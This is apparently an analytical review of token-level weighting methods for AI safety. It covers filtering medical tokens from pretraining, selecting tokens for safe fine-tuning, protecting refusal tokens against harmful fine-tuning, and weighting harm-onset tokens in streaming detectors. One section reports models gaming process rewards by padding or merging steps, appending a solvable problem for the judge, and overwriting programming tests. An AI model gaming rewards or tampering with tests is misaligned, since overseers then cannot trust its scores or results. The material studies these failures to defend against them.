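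Majority voting removes nearly all the false marks, but it finds fewer real errors than a single annotator would because it discards errors that most annotators miss. The translation experiments suggest that people often overlook errors. It would be better to collect every mark and then have people review each one, as long as they don't accept too many out of politeness.

Huang and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two kinds of label. They combined five systems, and each span's soft prediction was the share of systems that flagged it. This improved the correlation with the soft labels by about 5 percent on average but reduced the overlap with the majority labels by about the same amount.

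While developing their systems, they also used MaxIoU, a score that compares a system with the one annotator it matches best. A system would get full credit for agreeing with the fifth pharmacist, or with the least careful annotator.

### Telling the two apart

There is strong evidence that annotators overlook errors, but weaker evidence that their disagreements carry information, because none of these studies tests whether an unusual mark reflects something stable about the annotator who made it.

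Having annotators repeat their work blind would help show whether their disagreement is noise. If Ana marks the same directions again a month later, without seeing her earlier marks, and her two sets of marks differ as much as hers and Ben's do, her disagreement with Ben is probably noise. Riley and colleagues' translators could see the earlier marks, so the 81 to 83 percent that they kept overstates how consistent people are.

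Researchers could also train one detector on marks labelled with each annotator's identity and another on the same marks without it. If the first predicts marks on new texts better, the annotators differ in consistent ways. That alone wouldn't show that the differences are useful, since one person may consistently mark too much.

Researchers could test this by having annotators mark directions with known errors, including some that only a specialist would recognise, and counting how often a mark made by just one person falls on a real error. If lone marks by kidney specialists are right 60 percent of the time and lone marks by other pharmacists 5 percent of the time, researchers should record who made each mark in the dataset and give the specialists' marks more weight.

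Two annotators can disagree about a token's importance and both be right, because they may be thinking of harm to different patients. To check for this, they could state which patient they have in mind and what they expect to happen. If they give the same severity once they consider the same patient and the same chance that someone catches the mistake, their original disagreement was information about circumstances the label left out.

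## Does weighting the chosen tokens make models safer?

Even if annotators agreed on every token, training on their choices might not produce a safer model. Developers can use these choices in training by giving some tokens zero weight, keeping others close to their original probabilities, or giving more weight to tokens a detector needs to learn from. Researchers have reported large gains in several experiments, but most of those experiments changed more than the choice of tokens.

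### Removing tokens from pretraining data

Developers usually keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by dropping whole documents from its training data, which also discards the harmless text in those documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, dropped individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep related knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

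A small classifier flagged the medical tokens, and the researchers tried two ways of dropping them. Loss masking gives a flagged token a weight of 0, but the model still reads it as context for later tokens. Removal also replaces the token with a marker, so the model never sees it.

After token removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The gap could depend on how strictly each classifier was set, so the researchers also trained smaller models with between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens filtered out. Among models with the same level of medical knowledge, those trained with token filtering kept more knowledge of biology than those trained with document filtering.

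The 7,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the practical difference, since it comes from the loss on medical text, which filtering acts on directly. On multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams, both kinds of filtering left the model near chance, though token filtering lowered scores further on one set. The lost knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. Fine-tuning took 13 times as much text to restore it after token removal as after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

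Rathi and Radford then tested how much label errors matter. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Flipping a random tenth of its decisions would raise the error rate to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 89 = 19 percent. They found that small increases in error made filtering much less effective, while further increases did less damage. This is also good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, because a filter gets closer to random selection as more of its labels are flipped.

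A poor classifier can still work if developers lower its threshold so that it catches nearly all the medical tokens, along with many harmless ones. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains, though it performs worse in every subject. Coarse labels can also work, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering than those trained on token labels.

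However, random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. The goal is to find tokens that make a model better at medicine, but the classifier flags tokens about medicine. Rathi and Radford worry that some highly influential tokens could be missed because their influence is hard to trace. For example, a chemistry lesson that never mentions a drug might still help a model reason about drugs.

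Filtering also protects only against misuse. A model without medical knowledge is more dangerous to a patient who trusts it. One filtered model listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Developers would therefore have to teach such a model to refuse medical questions. Token removal made this easier. After the same refusal training, a model filtered this way refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not rise noticeably.

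### Removing tokens from fine-tuning data

A company that adapts a model to its own data can weaken the model's safety training, especially if the data includes harmful examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, propose a method called TOSS that removes the tokens responsible. They fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, and score each token in the company's data by the difference in loss:

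scoreₜ = log p_harmful(tokenₜ) − log p_useful(tokenₜ)

The score is a log ratio between two models, like DPO's implicit reward. If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the useful copy gives it 0.01, the score is log 20, or 3.0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset and gives the top 10 percent a weight of 0. A variant, TOSS-Pro, adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training data and repeats the process.

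The test dataset had about 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset, so a score of 50 means no improvement. HH and HEx-PHI test safety, and SlimOrca tests usefulness. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples.

| What training leaves out | Llama-3-8B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
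|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Whole examples (SEAL) | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS tokens | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro tokens | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

In the first row, dropping random tokens raised Llama-3's score on HEx-PHI to 65, so part of the apparent gain there didn't depend on which tokens were dropped. TOSS still beat random selection by 21 to 36 points on the safety tests, which is strong evidence that its choice of tokens matters. The judge wasn't given the token scores, so the result isn't circular in the way a weighted test can be.

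The comparison with methods that drop whole examples is less fair. Every method dropped 10 percent of the data, but about 20 percent of the examples were harmful, so even a perfect example filter would have left about half of them in. TOSS could use its 10 percent to remove the worst tokens from every harmful example. Li and colleagues also tested a version of TOSS that averages the token scores and drops whole examples. It did substantially worse, but the 10 percent limit would hold it back too.

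The HH results may also overstate how well TOSS works, because the harmful copy was trained on data from the same Anthropic collection as the test. On HEx-PHI, a separate test, TOSS's lead over random selection was smaller but still large. Both scores are based on which of two answers GPT-4o preferred, and the preferred answer could still be harmful.

### Protecting a refusal

Before building TOSS, Li and colleagues looked at where fine-tuning had changed the model. The largest shifts towards harmful behaviour came in the first few tokens of an answer, though some came later. Ignoring the first five tokens of every training example improved safety but made the model less useful, because the model also learns its new task from those tokens.

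Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had already found a similar concentration in safety training. The probabilities of models before and after training differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, because the models had mainly learned to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of its responses to a set of harmful requests. After such an opening, even a model without safety training usually continues safely, so there is little for training to change later in the answer.

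Qi and colleagues consider this a weakness and argue that safety training should reach deeper into the answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions. After this training, the model was safer in all three kinds of test that tried to get harmful answers from it, and its usefulness changed little. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the improvement.

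For that problem they propose the opposite emphasis, which is to protect the first few tokens during fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies each token's update by

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · log( pₜ⁰ / pₜ ) )

where pₜ⁰ is the original model's probability for the token, pₜ is the current model's, and σ is the logistic function. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more likely. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.02 if it is the third token of the answer but 0.89 if it is the thirtieth. The opening can therefore hardly move, while the rest of the answer adapts to the new task.

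After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9 percent of test requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the protected one. After fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations, the rates were 23.4 and 3.2 percent, and the model's summaries were nearly as good with protection. On math problems, however, protection lowered this model's accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 percent.

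A newer method, PACT, protects particular words instead of particular positions. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a model with and without safety training on harmful questions and picked the 50 vocabulary entries whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". When they raised the probability of these 50 entries in the model without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. When they did the same with 50 random entries, the rate was 35 percent. Making these words more likely can therefore trigger a refusal, but it might also make a model refuse harmless questions, which this test did not include.

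During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty when the relative probabilities of these words drift from those in the original model:

L = L_task + 3 · Σᵥ qₜ(v) · log( qₜ(v) / pₜ(v) ), averaged over positions t

The sum covers only the 50 words. In it, p comes from the model being trained, and q comes from the original model, with extra weight on the words that safety training had raised most.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows accuracy on each task and the percentage of requests from HarmBench, a safety test, that led to harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, 7% of these requests led to harmful answers.

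| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: harmful | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: harmful | News topics: accuracy | News topics: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 81.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' loss | 56.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 92.8 | 20.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT did far better than protecting the first five positions, but that older method worked much less well here than in its original experiments. The models, data and training settings all differ, so its weaker result may be partly due to settings that suited it poorly. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left the model about as safe as before (8 percent), and PACT lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 88.6 percent for little benefit.

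A second experiment, on news topics, shows how much the choice of words contributed. Each row adds one change to the row above it. StrongREJECT is another safety test.

| Penalty on drift | Accuracy | HarmBench: harmful | StrongREJECT: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words in the vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 | 36.7 |
| Only the 50 refusal words | 88.5 | 69.0 | 25.9 |
| Refusal words weighted by importance | 89.2 | 51.5 | 18.9 |
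| Original model reads some answers without the question | 88.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| The previous change fades later in the answer | 89.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 |

Choosing and weighting the words lowered the HarmBench rate by 21.5 points. The next change, which has nothing to do with choosing words, lowered it by another 41. In this change, PACT mixes in the probabilities the original model gives without the question. It does this because the original model is less likely to refuse when given a harmful question followed by a harmful answer, which makes it a poor example to follow. The table doesn't show whether this change would work as well with the whole vocabulary, so it can't establish that the 50 words are necessary.

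These methods measure which tokens control refusal, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this depends partly on how developers trained the model. If safety training reached further into the response, the most important tokens would probably be more spread out. Protecting the opening is a sensible way to preserve a model's existing training, but the harm is not necessarily there. In the methotrexate example, the patient's question is legitimate and the model should answer it, so protecting "I cannot" would not stop the model from writing "day" instead of "week".

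### Weighting the point where an answer turns harmful

Detectors can use token weights to learn when to raise an alarm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a detector with 0.8 billion parameters that reads an answer as another model writes it. At every token it estimates the probability that the answer so far is harmful. Each harmful training answer has a marked onset, where the harm begins. Tokens before the onset count as safe and later ones as harmful.

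The loss gives tokens within 16 places of the onset a weight of 5 in the first phase of training and 3 in the second, compared with 1 for other tokens. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and turns harmful in the middle. The 33 tokens around the onset make up 11 percent of the answer, but they get 38 percent of the total weight in the first phase and 27 percent in the second. Answers that are harmful from the first token get no extra weight, because they contain no transition for the model to learn.

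Because of that exception, the weighting had little effect at first. Only 2.2 percent of the harmful answers in the first phase had any safe text before the harm, too few for a weight of 5 to teach the detector where harm begins. The detector instead learned to judge the user's question and largely ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues showed this with 332 pairs of answers to the same question, one that turned harmful and one that stayed safe. The detector flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, and neither in 40.4 percent. On the harmful answers, it typically flagged harm 40 tokens too early.

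The second phase used 106,043 new answers. About half of the harmful ones began safely, and each safe answer had a harmful counterpart. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the models from the two phases. Average F1 on six safety tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 percent.

Lenin and colleagues credit this rise to the new data and the averaging. Both phases used onset weights, so the improvement is almost no evidence about whether the weighting helps. The researchers also designed the new data around the detector's mistakes, including those on these six tests. They excluded the test answers, but the scores may still overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence for weighting a detector, because they compared versions of their probe with and without the learned weights.

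The averaging also made the detector worse at locating harm. In an earlier round, the averaged model caught 47.6 percent of harmful turns in the middle of an answer, while the model from the second phase alone caught 72.6 percent. But the averaged model had the higher F1 on whole answers, 81.0 compared with 76.3. A developer who wants to stop an answer before the dangerous part appears might reasonably choose the second-phase model despite its lower F1.

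### How models game step rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it is scored on, so it can change the parts that count to get a better score, which it can't do with the already written text in a filtered dataset. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *ScalePRM* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with rewards from a process reward model.

One of their rewards combined the share of steps judged correct with the verdict on the whole solution:

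reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

The model learned to break simple calculations into many tiny steps. In one example, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. Suppose 4 of the 19 steps are wrong, so 79 percent are correct. Adding 20 trivial, correct steps raises the share to 90 percent and the reward by 0.04, without fixing any of the 4 errors. This design gave the lowest accuracy of those the researchers compared.

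Another reward led to the opposite behaviour. It gave each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and compared that with the average for all steps in a group of solutions. Each step of a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1, but the same solution written as one step earns 1 for that step. The model soon put its entire solution into a single step. The reward model still judged parts of that step separately, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

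A third design is closest to token weighting. It gives every token the advantage of the whole solution, then sets that advantage to 0 wherever the verdict on a step conflicts with it, so correct steps in a failed solution are not penalized. This design reached an average accuracy of 44.0 percent on three math tests, compared with 41.1 percent when every token received the same advantage. That lead is small for tests of this size, since two of the three have only 30 problems each. Without a penalty for extra steps, this design also led to increasingly long solutions. The reward model was less reliable on long solutions and marked few steps as wrong, so selecting tokens by its verdicts came to have little effect.

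Giving every token equal credit doesn't prevent gaming either. When Rahman and colleagues based the reward only on a verdict on the whole answer and set no rules for its format, models learned to add an unrelated problem they could already solve. The reward model judged that problem instead, and accuracy on the real tests fell almost to zero. The gaming stopped when the researchers allowed only one final answer, with nothing after it.

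Finer rewards might still discourage gaming, because honest partial progress earns some reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter model that could pass programming tasks by overwriting the tests. Sparse rewards required passing every test, while dense rewards depended on the share of tests passed. Cheating became established slightly later with dense rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the final rates of cheating were nearly the same.

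In this experiment, "dense" means partial credit for the whole program, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from rewards for individual steps or tokens. But it weakens the general claim that more detailed rewards prevent gaming. Dense rewards also caused the model, in two runs, to start writing meaninglessly long answers, apparently because these scored better than some honest attempts that were partly correct.

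A similar problem could arise with medical directions if the reward were the share of dosing phrases that are correct. A model could raise that share by repeating a correct phrase, such as "once a week", or by leaving out a dose it was unsure of. Fixed expert weights would be as vulnerable as learned ones if the model could change the number of weighted words in its answer.

### A test that could settle the question

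Almost all these gains involve harm that is visible in the text, such as a forbidden subject or an answer that should have been a refusal. A classifier can recognise these without knowing what will happen to the reader. But when the word "day" is wrongly used in a prescription, it still looks like ordinary, helpful text. Chang and colleagues targeted errors of this kind with a weighted loss for air traffic control, but their weighted model also had an extra pass through the training data, which could also explain any improvement.

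The experiments also tend to change several things at once. TOSS has the most useful comparison because it includes random tokens. PACT's second experiment tests all words separately from chosen and weighted ones. Neither paper compares its choice of tokens with weights set by experts.

A decisive test would train the same model on the same medical directions in four ways:

| Weights | How to set them |
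|---|---|
| Expert | Pharmacists rate each kind of information before training |
| Learned | A procedure sets them from recorded outcomes |
| Random | The expert weights, shuffled among the tokens of each answer |
| Equal | Every token gets 1 |

Any difference in results between the expert and random weights must then come from which tokens get the weight, as in Zhai and colleagues' shuffling test. All four models should have the same number of passes through the data, the same total weight per answer and the same tuning effort. Each version also needs several training runs, because results can vary between them. Since expert ratings and recorded outcomes cost money, a fifth model could use equal weights, with that money going to more training examples.

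The measure of harm must not use the weights, or the test would risk the same circularity as the air traffic control experiment. Pharmacists who had no part in setting the weights could estimate the expected harm of each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They should judge severity as well as count errors. The test should also record how often each model refuses or leaves out the dose, since a model that gives no useful answers would make few mistakes.

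Serious errors are rare, so the test would have to be large. If equal weighting leads to 5 dangerous schedules per 1,000 answers and expert weighting halves that, researchers would need about 9,400 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A program could check the routine answers against official prescribing information and send the rest to the pharmacists, along with a random sample of those it passed.

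The researchers should then repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning, where the model can game the weights. If the expert-weighted model scores higher on its own reward but the pharmacists find no less harm in its output, it has probably learned to write more of the highly weighted tokens.
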